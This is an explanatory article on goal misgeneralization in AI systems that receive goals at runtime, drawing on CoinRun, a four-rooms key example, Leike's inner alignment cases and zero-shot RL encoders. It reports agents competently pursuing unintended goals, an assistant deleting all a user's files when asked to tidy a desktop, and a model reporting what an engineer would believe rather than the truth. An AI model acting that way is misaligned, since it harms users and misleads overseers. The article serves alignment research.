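# Misread goals in AI systems that receive their goals at runtime

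## What does it mean to give an AI system its goal at runtime?

An AI system that takes actions can get its goal in one of two ways. Its developers can train the goal into it, so that it pursues the same goal every time it runs, as a chess program trained to win does. Or they can train it to accept a goal as an input, which the user supplies at runtime, after the system is built. For example, a user might tell a warehouse robot to "bring the blue crate to door four".

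The difference matters to AI safety because training can instil the wrong goal even when developers reward exactly the right behaviour. Giving a system its goal at runtime is meant to avoid this by not instilling any particular goal during training.

Much of the relevant research comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent (the program that acts) observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

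### How training can instil the wrong goal

The standard example is a platform game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play it. The player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin, which is the only reward in the game. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The levels varied, so memorising a route would not help, and the agent became good at reaching the coin. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

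The reward was correct, since the agent received it for getting the coin and for nothing else. But the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and training could not distinguish between them. Going right was apparently easier to learn. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained with a correct signal competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its developers intended.

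The researchers inferred from the agent's behaviour that it had learned to go right. To check that it wasn't heading for the end wall instead, they made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the system that estimates how good each situation is gave its highest scores to positions just in front of the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but someone first has to suspect that the coin's position needs varying.

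In a capability failure, the system does nothing competent. In CoinRun, for example, the agent dies or gets stuck, which Langosco and colleagues illustrate by changing the contrast of its view of the game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a single agent that showed both kinds of failure. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward as it came in. Doing nothing would have scored around zero, so a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that fails to act competently.

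More skill may not help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions should reduce capability failures, but if the scoring is biased, they also make the agent more competent at planning towards the wrong outcome.

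To draw the line between the two failures formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a policy did. One treats the policy as pursuing some reward function R and averages over the candidates:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R),

where η(R) is the weight that each candidate gets in advance. The other explanation, p_dev(τ), treats the policy as a device, a rule for acting with no goal behind it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new environment is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. In a small grid environment this sorted the cases as it should. A policy that kept walking to the goal's old position came out as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, the same as a policy that found the goal wherever it was, while one that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere came out at about 0.07. The researchers concede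 that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues use a looser test that also covers systems outside reinforcement learning. It requires that the system could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but that its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The system does not have to represent that other goal internally or desire it. Likewise, "effective goal" here means only the goal that a system's behaviour serves. Researchers often measure it by scoring behaviour against both the intended goal and the suspected substitute. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this to check that agents with poor scores on the intended goal were pursuing a substitute and had not just become incompetent.

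### Policies that take a goal as an input

The CoinRun agent has a policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action a in state s and does not take a goal as input. Whatever the agent pursues is encoded in its trained parameters, so changing it requires retraining.

A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), chooses an action a based on both the current state s and a goal g, so the same trained network should behave differently in the same state when g changes. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of one agent with many goals to Leslie Kaelbling's work in 1993. A common training set-up, also used in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), gives a reward of −1 at every step until the agent reaches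 g and 0 when it does. The agent therefore earns the most reward by reaching g in the fewest steps. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) lists robotic manipulation and the automation of digital user interfaces among the uses of goal-conditioned reinforcement learning.

Universal value functions are one way to handle the problem that an agent with many possible goals cannot practise all of them from every starting point. An ordinary value function V(s) estimates how much reward an agent can expect from state s onwards. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) added the goal as a second input, so that V(s, g) estimates how well placed the agent is in state s if its goal is g. In one version, a network φ turns the state into a list of numbers, a second network ψ does the same for the goal, and a simple operation such as a dot product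 combines them: V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g). The network ψ is a goal encoder, the learned part of a system that turns a goal specification into an internal representation used to choose actions. The aim is to estimate values for combinations of state and goal that training left out. In a maze of four rooms, Schaul and colleagues supplied correct values only for goals in three of the rooms, and the resulting function could still guide an agent to goals in the fourth. Training had included the fourth room's locations as states, and features shared between the two networks let the system apply what it had learned about those states to the same locations as goals.

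Hindsight relabelling addresses another shortage, a lack of successes to learn from. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, give the example of a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have succeeded if the net had been further to the right. Their method stores each attempt twice, once with its original goal and once with a goal that the agent did reach, usually the state it ended up in, so that a failure at one goal becomes a demonstration of another. They tested this on a string of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the agent has to match a target string. The agent gets −1 at every step until it succeeds, and on long strings it almost never succeeds by chance. A standard algorithm could solve strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. The technique is still in everyday use, and the 2026 experiments by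 Sakib and colleagues rely on it to produce their training goals. With relabelling, much of what an agent practises as a goal depends on which states it has happened to reach.

### What a goal can look like as an input

The goal specification is the input that states the goal, and it need not be a sentence. Colas and colleagues describe a goal in reinforcement learning as a pair consisting of a compact representation of the goal, which the policy receives, and a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. The function produces the reward during training. A user who later types in a goal normally supplies only the representation and relies on the system to have learned what counts as achieving that goal.

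The most literal way to specify a goal is to give a target state. In the robot experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the goal was a position in space for a box or a puck, and the robot succeeded if the object ended up within a fixed distance of that position. A target can also be an image of how the scene should look. Or it can specify only one property, such as an object's horizontal position but not its height.

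A reward function is more flexible because it can score any outcome without naming a particular one. The critical essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal in which the user asks for something broad, such as better fitness, and the system builds a reward function from heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. The proposal combines two ways of specifying a goal, since the system turns the user's sentence into a formula for the learning process.

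A goal can be given as a vector, which is a list of numbers, or as a sentence. A "one-hot" vector is all zeros except for a single 1 that marks the chosen item on a fixed menu of goals. Other vectors hold weights that set how much each of several objectives should count. Sentences can express goals that are awkward to put in vectors, including relations ("sort objects by size") and sequences of tasks. *ACTRCE* (2019) compared the two forms by giving agents the same instructions either as sentences or as one-hot vectors. Only the agents given sentences could carry out instructions that had not occurred in training. This is expected because "red box" shares a word with "red ball", whereas item 17 on a menu has nothing in common with item 16 that a system could use. But a system that uses such similarities to work out a new goal can also get the goal wrong.

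### From intention to behaviour

Whatever form the specification takes, the path from what a person wants to what the system does has four stages, joined by three steps:

intended goal → goal specification → encoded goal → behaviour.

The intended goal is what the person wants to happen, and the specification g is what they put in. The encoder turns g into a representation z = e(g), and the policy picks actions based on the state and z. In most systems z is a list of numbers that nobody can read at a glance, but *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020) describes a robot controller in which z is an image. One part of the system takes an instruction and a camera image and generates an image of the scene with the next step completed. Another part moves the robot to make the scene match that image. If the arm goes to the wrong place, an engineer can look at the generated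 image to see whether the goal was already wrong there.

The chain can break at any of the three steps. The person may give a misstated goal, one worded so badly that even a correct reading of the specification produces a result they did not want. The fitness proposal has this risk because a person can raise their step count without getting fitter.

A goal is misread when the specification is fine but the system maps it to something else. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that is asked to clean up a user's desktop and deletes all the files. Few people would take that request as an order to destroy their documents, though one could argue that the user should have been more precise, and the line between a badly stated goal and a misread one takes some work to draw.

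A system may also encode the goal correctly but fail to act on it. Sakib and colleagues come close to isolating this case. They gave a simulated walking robot in a large maze a goal representation computed exactly from the map, so the encoding itself could not introduce a misreading. With one of their two learning algorithms, the robot reached the goal 30% of the time, about the same as with a learned encoding (32%). Giving the network a richer description of the robot's own position raised success to 84%, so the problem was evidently not in the goal encoding.

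Failures of this last sort are usually capability failures. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* likewise uses "execution errors" only for cases where the model understood the task but made a mistake carrying it out, and counts a misunderstood goal as a problem of misaligned goals. The division is less clear in a real network than in the diagram. Sakib and colleagues point out that the methods they compare join the goal representation to the state and feed both through further layers, so some of the "reading" may happen in those layers.

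### Why supplying goals at runtime looks promising

People hope to avoid a hidden objective, which is a goal that training has fixed in the system but that is not stated in its input or known to its operators. In the CoinRun experiment, "go right" was a hidden objective until somebody moved the coin and revealed it. The worry is older than that experiment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Evan Hubinger separated the problem of matching the training objective to human goals from the problem of matching the objective a model actually pursues to the training objective. *What is inner alignment?* adds that when a neural network has learned something like a reward function, that function is usually implicit and hard to inspect.

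Giving the goal as an input seems to help with this in several ways. Training no longer rewards a single objective, so an agent can't rely on one behavior that happens to coincide with it. Suppose CoinRun's designers had named a different target in each episode, sometimes the coin and sometimes a particular ledge or crate, with the targets scattered around the level. An agent that always went right would have failed most of the time, and it would have needed to use the goal input to earn reward reliably. This extends the idea of placing the coins randomly by varying the goal as well as the position.

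Operators can also read a goal given at runtime, log it and compare it with what the system did, which they can't do with a preference spread across millions of parameters. And they can change it without retraining. The proposal behind the fitness example relies on this. Users report how satisfied they are, and the reward function adapts to correct any misalignment. OpenAI has adopted something like this approach as policy. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, which its models should not pursue autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of command that includes the instructions of developers and users.

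These advantages surely make a system with a visible, replaceable goal easier to oversee than one without. But a goal input controls only the part of the goal that people specify through it. Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, trained agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could set some goals and not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain the choice. Even for goals that an input can set, the system has to learn what each input means from a limited set of examples, and it can generalize wrongly from them too.

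## Why might the error move instead of disappearing?

The relocation objection is the claim that supplying goals at runtime moves goal misgeneralization into the reading of goals instead of removing it. A system with a goal input may not need a built-in goal, but it does need a rule for turning the input into behaviour. It gets that rule from training, which is also where the CoinRun agent got "go right". The argument has four premises:

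1. The system learns from examples how to turn a goal specification into behaviour.
2. More than one mapping from specifications to behaviour fits those examples.
3. Some of these mappings come apart off-distribution, that is, in situations or for goals or wordings unlike those in training.
4. The system keeps its skills there, so it can competently pursue whichever goal its mapping picks out.

If all four hold, a system can do everything its users ask during training and still misread a perfectly good specification later.

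Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made an early version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider a system whose programmers write the planner by hand and train only a model that predicts reward, which the planner uses to compare plans. This prevents some ways of ending up with a wrong goal, because training corrects a bad prediction even when it leads to a good action. But they point out that the learned model of the objective is still "underdetermined off-distribution", meaning that the training data don't determine what it will predict in unfamiliar cases.

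They also describe two ways a system can get information about the training objective. Training can build the objective into what the system pursues, or the system can learn about it from its input, in which case it may know about the objective without pursuing it. They suggest that the system's representation of the objective could be less stable if it comes from the input. A goal given at runtime has to come from the input, so training must teach the system to act on the specification as well as understand it.

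### Four keys in four rooms

In a made-up example, an agent works in a house with four rooms. Throughout training, the red key is in the north room, the blue key in the east, the green key in the south and the yellow key in the west. Each episode starts with a randomly chosen colour as the goal specification, and the agent succeeds if the first key it picks up is that colour.

An agent with the fixed objective "go north" succeeds only when the colour is red, which is 25% of the time. Training removes this objective, as supporters of the goal input hope, because an agent that uses the input can succeed four times as often.

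But an agent can use the input in more than one way. One encoder reads "red" as the red key, while another reads "red" as the north room, "blue" as the east room, and so on. Both score 100% in training, so the reward doesn't favor either. If someone then shuffles the keys at random, the first encoder still succeeds every time. The second still sends the agent to the north room when the input is "red", where it picks up whichever key is there, and that is the red key only 25% of the time.

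The success rate alone can't distinguish the room reader from an agent that grabs keys at random, which would also score 25%. The room reader's route does show that it is competent, because it heads straight for the north room every time the input is "red". Learned robot policies can behave like this too. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports nine tests that both swapped and shifted the objects, and in all nine the policy went after the object in the familiar position instead of the one named.

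Now suppose the designers shuffle the keys in 10% of training episodes. The room reader's training score becomes 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 25% = 92.5%, which gives training a gap of 7.5 points to act on.

| Policy | Keys never shuffled | Keys shuffled in 10% of episodes | Keys always shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes north whatever the input | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Reads "red" as the north room | 100% | 92.5% | 25% |
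| Reads "red" as the red key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Whether 7.5 points is enough depends on how close training gets to the best possible score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* treats ordinary training as a search that may stop at any policy whose average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within some tolerance ε of the maximum. The researchers prove that if α, the share of training situations in which pursuing the substitute goal can reduce reward, is at most ε, then at least one policy within the tolerance will pursue the substitute in deployment. In the house, α is 7.5%, because three-quarters of the shuffled episodes put the wrong key in the expected room. So training eliminates the room reader if it always ends within 5 points of the maximum, but may leave it in place if it can stop 10 points short. With only 1% of episodes shuffled, the room reader would score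 just 0.75 points below the maximum.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists but, by design, does not cover how likely training is to find it. In practice, a little variety can be enough, as it largely was in CoinRun.

Partial misreadings are harder to train away. An encoder could read each of the four words as either a key or a room, so 2⁴ = 16 encoders score 100% when the keys never move, and only one of them is right about every word. With 10% of episodes shuffled, an encoder that misreads only "blue" scores about 98.1%, just 1.9 points below a perfect score. In a house with a hundred rooms and a hundred colours, misreading one colour would lower the score by about a tenth of a point. Adding goals therefore weakens the pressure against any one misreading, unless what the system learns about the other words carries over, as it often will. A network that has learned to look for the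 right colour in ninety-nine cases would probably do the same in the hundredth, but that is a guess about how networks generalize, and the training score provides little evidence either way.

### Leike's version: an agent that never sees its reward

The alignment researcher Jan Leike reaches a similar conclusion from meta-reinforcement learning in *What is inner alignment?*. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to learn tasks, rather than learning one task as in ordinary reinforcement learning. During training, the agent attempts each of a series of new tasks several times, keeping its memory between attempts, and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did. Afterwards, the agent can work out an unfamiliar maze or game from the rewards it receives there.

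Leike then removes those rewards, so the agent gets only observations while it works on a task, both in training and after deployment. During training, the developers still use a reward function to score the agent after each task. To score well, the agent has to judge from its observations how well it is doing, so training pushes it to form an internal version of the reward function. Leike calls the agent inner misaligned if this internal version doesn't match the reward function its developers want on test-time tasks.

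Leike's simplest illustration is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several slot machines. Normally each machine returns a reward, but in Leike's version it returns a list of numbers o. The reward is r = f(o), where f is a fixed function. The agent never observes r, so it has to learn an approximation of f to choose well. If new machines return lists of a different kind, the approximation can be wrong, even though f hasn't changed and the agent explores as efficiently as before.

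For instance, suppose each list has two numbers, f returns the first, and the two numbers were always equal in training. An agent that had learned to use the second number would have made no mistakes in training. If it later had to choose between a machine that returns (1, 9) and one that returns (5, 2), it would choose the machine with the 9 and earn 1 instead of 5.

The bandit only partly fits the relocation objection. Since f is the same in every task, nobody gives the agent a goal at runtime, and what it has learned is closer to a hidden objective. Leike's examples with language models do put the goal in the input. One is the few-shot prompt, in which a user shows a model what to do with several worked examples. A model trained with reinforcement learning to follow such prompts better might still infer the wrong task from a new prompt and plan its answer for that task.

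His clearest case is a model that learns to play board games from written rules. Each training episode introduces a new game, and the model plays it several times against a fixed opponent. To succeed, it has to work out the aim of the game from the rules and plan moves towards it. After training, people invent their own games and describe them in ways unfamiliar to the model, perhaps in another language. If the model misunderstands the aim, it can score poorly however well it plans.

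A model might be given the rules of a game that players win by losing all their pieces. If every game in training had rewarded capturing pieces, the model might take capturing to be the goal here too, and the better it was at capturing, the more reliably it would lose. The error would be in the model's reading of the goal, since the people at the table stated it correctly.

Leike adds that a system can cause the unfamiliar situations itself. A game-playing model that used toxic language might drive away some of its users, and those who stayed might prefer different kinds of games whose winning conditions the model misunderstands. Even if developers had tested the model thoroughly on the original users' games, they would not have tested it on these.

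He doubts that such failures would surprise people who have worked on meta-reinforcement learning, and he thinks developers can correct them by retraining on the new tasks, as long as they have a reward function they trust for those tasks. He also grants that it is in a way unreasonable to expect a system to know which generalization its designers had in mind. But he worries that a system that guesses wrong may pursue the wrong goal competently.

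### When training leaves the choice open

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally state the general argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between the training objective U and a rival objective Ũ if the same policies are optimal for both under every condition in training. The rival diverges substantially if, under some other condition, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. They prove that if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and may produce any agent that is optimal under the training conditions, it may produce one that pursues Ũ under new conditions.

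The house with fixed keys meets this definition, with U rewarding the named colour and Ũ rewarding the room that went with it in training. Once the designers shuffle even a few episodes, the room reader is no longer optimal, so this proof no longer covers it and only the result about approximate training does.

Friedl and colleagues mainly study systems that answer questions, and a question works much like a goal specification. In one example, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are accurate. When it later gets code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, it could report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. Both policies were perfect in training. The researchers prove that if the engineer would make mistakes in some conditions outside training, a training method with no preference between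 equally capable agents may produce the one that imitates the engineer, even if the engineer made no mistakes during training. They assume that the agent and its developers share a vocabulary and that each question refers unambiguously to one fact, so the problem can arise even when the wording is clear.

The "impossibility" in the title means that we cannot be certain. The proof also assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the policies that score equally well, and real training is surely more likely to produce some than others. How worried to be probably depends mainly on this assumption. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if the data cannot separate the intended objective from many others, most systems that score well will have learned one of the others, because there are more of them. But the number of wrong readings determines how likely a wrong reading is only if training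 picks among the possible readings more or less evenly.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found strong regularities in which objects trained agents choose. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, some with one target and some with two targets in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had never rewarded or penalised a choice between two objects, yet each agent's choices were regular enough to summarise by giving every object a score. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice for 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

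The preferences also followed patterns. Agents generally kept a stronger preference for their target's shape than for its colour, and the cross shape had the most influence of any feature. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. Brown and Young could predict much of an agent's behaviour from its training history, using a simple model of how such preferences develop. So when training is consistent with several goals, which one an agent learns is at least partly predictable.

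It is harder to tell whether such patterns hold across different systems. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It generally went to the gem, following colour over shape, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in Brown and Young's mazes. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result in a simpler environment and found outliers, roughly 1 in 500, in how agents learned to solve a task. A developer who had seen only a few dozen training runs could easily miss such an outlier.

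A learning method's preference for some solutions can also favour the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues expect that in most cases several wrong objectives will be simpler than the right one, so a method that favours simple solutions would tend to find them. In the house, a room's fixed position may well be easier to learn than the colour of a small object inside it. They also give an example in which the data contain the answer but training cannot use it. Only pressing a button turns on a lamp, after a ten-second delay, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But training selects agents by their behaviour, and an agent that tries to press the button behaves identically to one that tries to light the lamp.

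None of these agents received a goal as an input. Those in the 2023 experiment by Dorn and colleagues did, though the input could set only some of the goals. The agents pursued a mixture of goals, and the researchers propose that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, which they call implicit goal conditioning. If they are right, the surroundings act as a second goal input that nobody designed. The room reader is a simple version of this, since it relies on where things usually are instead of looking at the key. But a mixture of goals does not by itself show that agents misread their input. An agent might also use its surroundings to decide what the input doesn't specify, and a better encoder would not help with that.

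### Does the argument prove too much?

The premises of the relocation objection hold for every learned system, including spam filters and programs that recognise faces. Each has a learned mapping, and any finite set of examples fits many mappings. Hubinger and colleagues compare the problem to the ordinary ways in which machine learning fails to generalize. Much machine learning works well even though these premises hold, so they are not a reason to expect goal inputs to fail.

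This reply defeats the strong version of the objection, that the error must reappear. The premises show only that it can. This still matters because part of the appeal of runtime goals was that a system with no particular goal trained into it could not have learned the wrong one. Such a system can still learn the wrong way of reading goals, and a perfect training score does not rule this out.

The agent's assumed competence also makes a misread goal different from a spam filter's mistakes. A filter that misjudges an email produces one wrong label, whereas an agent that misreads its goal may organise a long series of actions around the wrong one. Ngo and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which required a key. In a new environment, it kept skilfully collecting keys, though most were no use for opening boxes.

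The argument doesn't establish that the amount of error stays the same when it moves. In the house, if the keys mostly stay put, the room reader does much better than the agent that always goes north. The two tie only when the keys are placed randomly each time. In other settings, a misread goal could do more damage than a fixed one, because an agent that can pursue a hundred different goals has a wider range of skills to misapply than one that can only go north.

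The premises can also fail. If engineers write a route planner by hand and users give it map coordinates, the system has no learned mapping to get wrong, but this works only for goals that can be expressed as coordinates. If the keys stay in the same place after deployment as before it, the room reader's mistake never matters. A system that loses its skills in unfamiliar conditions has a capability failure, which may be serious but does not involve pursuing the wrong goal.

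How often misreadings occur depends on which mappings training tends to find and how often those mappings give different results in deployment. Both have to be measured. The harm they do depends on the task. Fetching the wrong key wastes time, while deleting the wrong files may be impossible to undo. A user who asks for the red key and gets the blue one can at least see the mistake if they check the key.

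## How do learned goal encoders fail on goals unlike those in training?

The best-controlled experiments on misread goals use agents that receive a target state or a reward function. But most of these experiments record only whether the agent reached its goal, so their results don't show whether an agent that failed was pursuing a different goal or got stuck.

How a goal encoder fails depends on how it works. One common design learns to represent a target state as a by-product of learning a value function. Another compresses a whole reward function into a short vector, and its errors are simple enough to work out by hand.

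### Describing a goal by its distances

*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by how long it takes to reach it from every possible starting point. If three rooms A, B and C are in a row, one step apart, the distances from A, B and C are (0, 1, 2) for goal A and (2, 1, 0) for goal C. These lists leave out what the rooms look like. A continuous world has too many states to list, so the paper uses a function d*(s, g) that gives the shortest travel time from any state s to the goal g.

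The researchers prove two theorems about this description. The first is that some policy given only the current state and the distances does as well, for every start and goal, as the best policy given the goal itself. In the row of rooms, an agent in B with the list (2, 1, 0) can move to the neighbouring room with the smaller number.

The second theorem is that the description ignores irrelevant detail. Two photographs of the same arrangement of objects in different light get the same distances, because the light doesn't affect how long it takes to reach that arrangement. This assumes that each photograph matches only one possible arrangement.

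Both theorems are about exact distances, which a real system has to estimate. The practical version has three steps:

1. Train a value function of the form V(s, g) = ψ(s) · φ(g) on recorded behaviour. Here ψ encodes the state and φ encodes the goal, as in a universal value function.
2. Keep φ(g) as the description of the goal.
3. Train a separate policy π(a | s, φ(g)) to act on it.

The first step captures distance because value shrinks as distance grows. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and each step of delay multiplies that reward by 0.99, a goal 10 steps away is worth about 0.90 and a goal 100 steps away about 0.37. A value function that is accurate for every state must encode the goal in a way that reflects how far away it is.

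Park and colleagues tested this on OGBench, a set of simulated mazes and robot-arm tasks in which agents learn only from recorded data. On 13 tasks where the agent receives exact positions, agents trained with an algorithm called GCIVL averaged 41% success with the distance-based encoding, 34% with the unprocessed goal, and 35% with the best of four other learned encodings. Success rose from 35% to 60% on a task with two cubes, but fell from 47% to 31% on a task where a four-legged robot had to dribble a ball to a target.

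On seven further tasks, the agents saw only images. The new encoding matched or beat the alternatives on five and scored zero on the other two, which were button puzzles. Agents that received the raw goal image solved those puzzles 22% and 65% of the time. The researchers suspect this is because of when the network combines the goal with the current view. The raw-image agents stacked the two images and processed them together, while an encoder has to process the goal separately. The raw-image agents also scored zero when the researchers made them process the images separately.

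Did the puzzle agents produce some other pattern of lights, or did they press buttons aimlessly? A success rate of zero fits both.

In three environments, the researchers added random noise to the goals after training. Agents with the distance-based encoding coped better than agents with the raw goal, as the second theorem would suggest. This is the closest these experiments come to testing unfamiliar goals, but a noisy version of a familiar goal is only mildly unfamiliar. For a goal in a region that the recorded data barely cover, the value function may get the distances wrong, and the theorems would then not apply because they assume correct distances.

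### Compressing a reward function into a vector

Unlike a target state, which picks out one outcome, a reward function scores all of them. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, a system receives a new reward function after training and has to act on it without further practice. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) compares the main ways of doing this.

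Successor features are the simpler method. The system describes each state by a few features, such as whether a robot is indoors and how much charge it has left, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. During training it learns the successor features, which are the totals of each feature it can expect from each action onward, with later amounts counting for less. When a new reward function arrives, the system fits the weights to it and computes the value of each action as the weighted sum of that action's totals. If the reward is not a weighted sum of the features, the system in effect replaces it with the closest one that is.

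Forward-backward representations don't need a separate choice of features, because the system learns them along with its predictions. It trains two networks. The output of F(s, a, z) summarises where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for task z, and B(s′) describes a place s′. Their dot product estimates how much time the agent will spend at s′, relative to how common that place is in the training data. To encode a reward function r, the system multiplies each state's features by its reward and takes the average:

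z = E[B(s) r(s)].

It then picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. This works because the value of an action is the time spent at each place multiplied by the reward there, averaged over places: E[F · B(s′) r(s′)]. Since F doesn't depend on s′, it can be moved outside the average, which leaves F · z. If the two networks are accurate, the short vector z contains everything about the reward that the agent needs.

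Problems arise when z has too few dimensions. Suppose the agent can walk to any of four equally likely cells and stay there. B has two features, one for left or right and one for top or bottom. The last column of the table shows z · B(s), the reward that the system can reconstruct from z.

| Cell | Left–right feature | Top–bottom feature | Actual reward | Reconstructed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
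| Top-left | −1 | +1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Top-right | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bottom-left | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Bottom-right | +1 | −1 | 2.5 | −0.25 |

The first entry of z is (−3 + 0 + 1 + 2.5) / 4 = 0.125, and the second is (3 + 0 + 1 − 2.5) / 4 = 0.375. With these values, the reconstructed reward is highest in the top-right cell. The agent takes the shortest route there and stays, although that cell is worth 0 and the one next to it is worth 3.

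The encoding partly reflects the rewards. The right-hand cells are worth slightly more on average than the left-hand ones (1.25 against 1), and the top cells are worth more than the bottom ones (1.5 against 0.75). The system combined these two facts into "top-right" but lost the fact that the two good cells are at opposite corners. The user supplied the right rewards and the agent acted competently, so this is a misread goal rather than a misstated one or a capability failure.

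More training wouldn't fix this either. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, points out that a vector z of limited size must give some different reward functions the same code. He proves that the best policy for a given z maximises the average of all the reward functions that share it. If rewards at different places are independent of each other, as in white noise, that average is exactly the reconstructed reward in the table. (With other features the formula for z may need rescaling, but these two are uncorrelated and equally large, so it doesn't.) Top-right is therefore the best choice on average across all the reward functions with the code (0.125, 0.375), and a perfectly trained agent would choose it. If the agent can reach the highest point of the reconstructed reward, the best policy is to go straight there rather than hedge. Ollivier adds that forward-backward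 agents, whose policies depend on the learned F, match this ideal only if F was trained perfectly.

A third feature that is +1 for top-right and bottom-left and −1 for the other two cells does fix it. Its entry in z is (−3 + 0 − 1 − 2.5) / 4 = −1.625, far larger in magnitude than the other two, and the reconstructed reward becomes 1.875 at top-left and −1.125 at top-right. The agent now goes to the best cell. Di Ventura and colleagues note that, with enough features, forward-backward representations can in theory represent any reward function. The loss therefore comes from finite size and imperfect learning, not from the method itself.

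Training could leave the third feature out. Suppose every reward function in training were the sum of a left-right preference and a top-bottom preference. Two features would reconstruct all of them exactly, so a third would add nothing. The encoder would appear to work perfectly until someone gave it a goal that depended on the combination of the two preferences. Di Ventura and colleagues expect a similar pattern in real systems. Because forward-backward representations generalize across tasks, their fit gets worse on rewards far from those in training.

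Making the vector longer did little to reduce the total error when Di Ventura and colleagues compared methods in a grid of four rooms with 104 cells, which was small enough to compute the errors exactly. As the forward-backward vector grew, the error from compressing the agent's movements into it shrank, but the error in learning how its predictions should vary with the task grew. These are errors in value, so they measure how much reward an agent might lose but not where it would go.

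Ollivier also shows that the best features by this standard can be narrow. If an agent can get anywhere quickly and its vector has just one entry, the best use of that entry under a broad class of assumptions about rewards is to compare the rewards at two places. The agent then goes to whichever has the higher reward, and rewards anywhere else don't affect what it does. Ollivier takes this as a sign that the assumptions don't match the tasks people care about. He suggests training on a mixture of different kinds of reward, but says it is unclear how much that would help.

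### Values that leak through walls

In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Kang, Kim and Oh (2026) report the nearest equivalent of the four-cell calculation in trained agents. For agents that had learned to navigate a maze, they fixed a goal and mapped the learned value V(s, g) at every position. With an ordinary network and the GCIVL algorithm, positions just across a wall from the goal had high values, even though the way round was long. The values followed straight-line distance when they should have followed travel time, an error the researchers call overgeneralization.

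They then tested whether the network's architecture or its training objective was responsible. A rival method called QRL had produced a clean map, but it differed from GCIVL in both respects. Its network can only output a quasimetric, which is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ between the outward and return journeys, as when climbing a hill takes longer than coming down. The researchers swapped the two methods' networks. GCIVL leaked less with the quasimetric network, and QRL failed to learn usable values with the ordinary one, so the clean map had come from the architecture.

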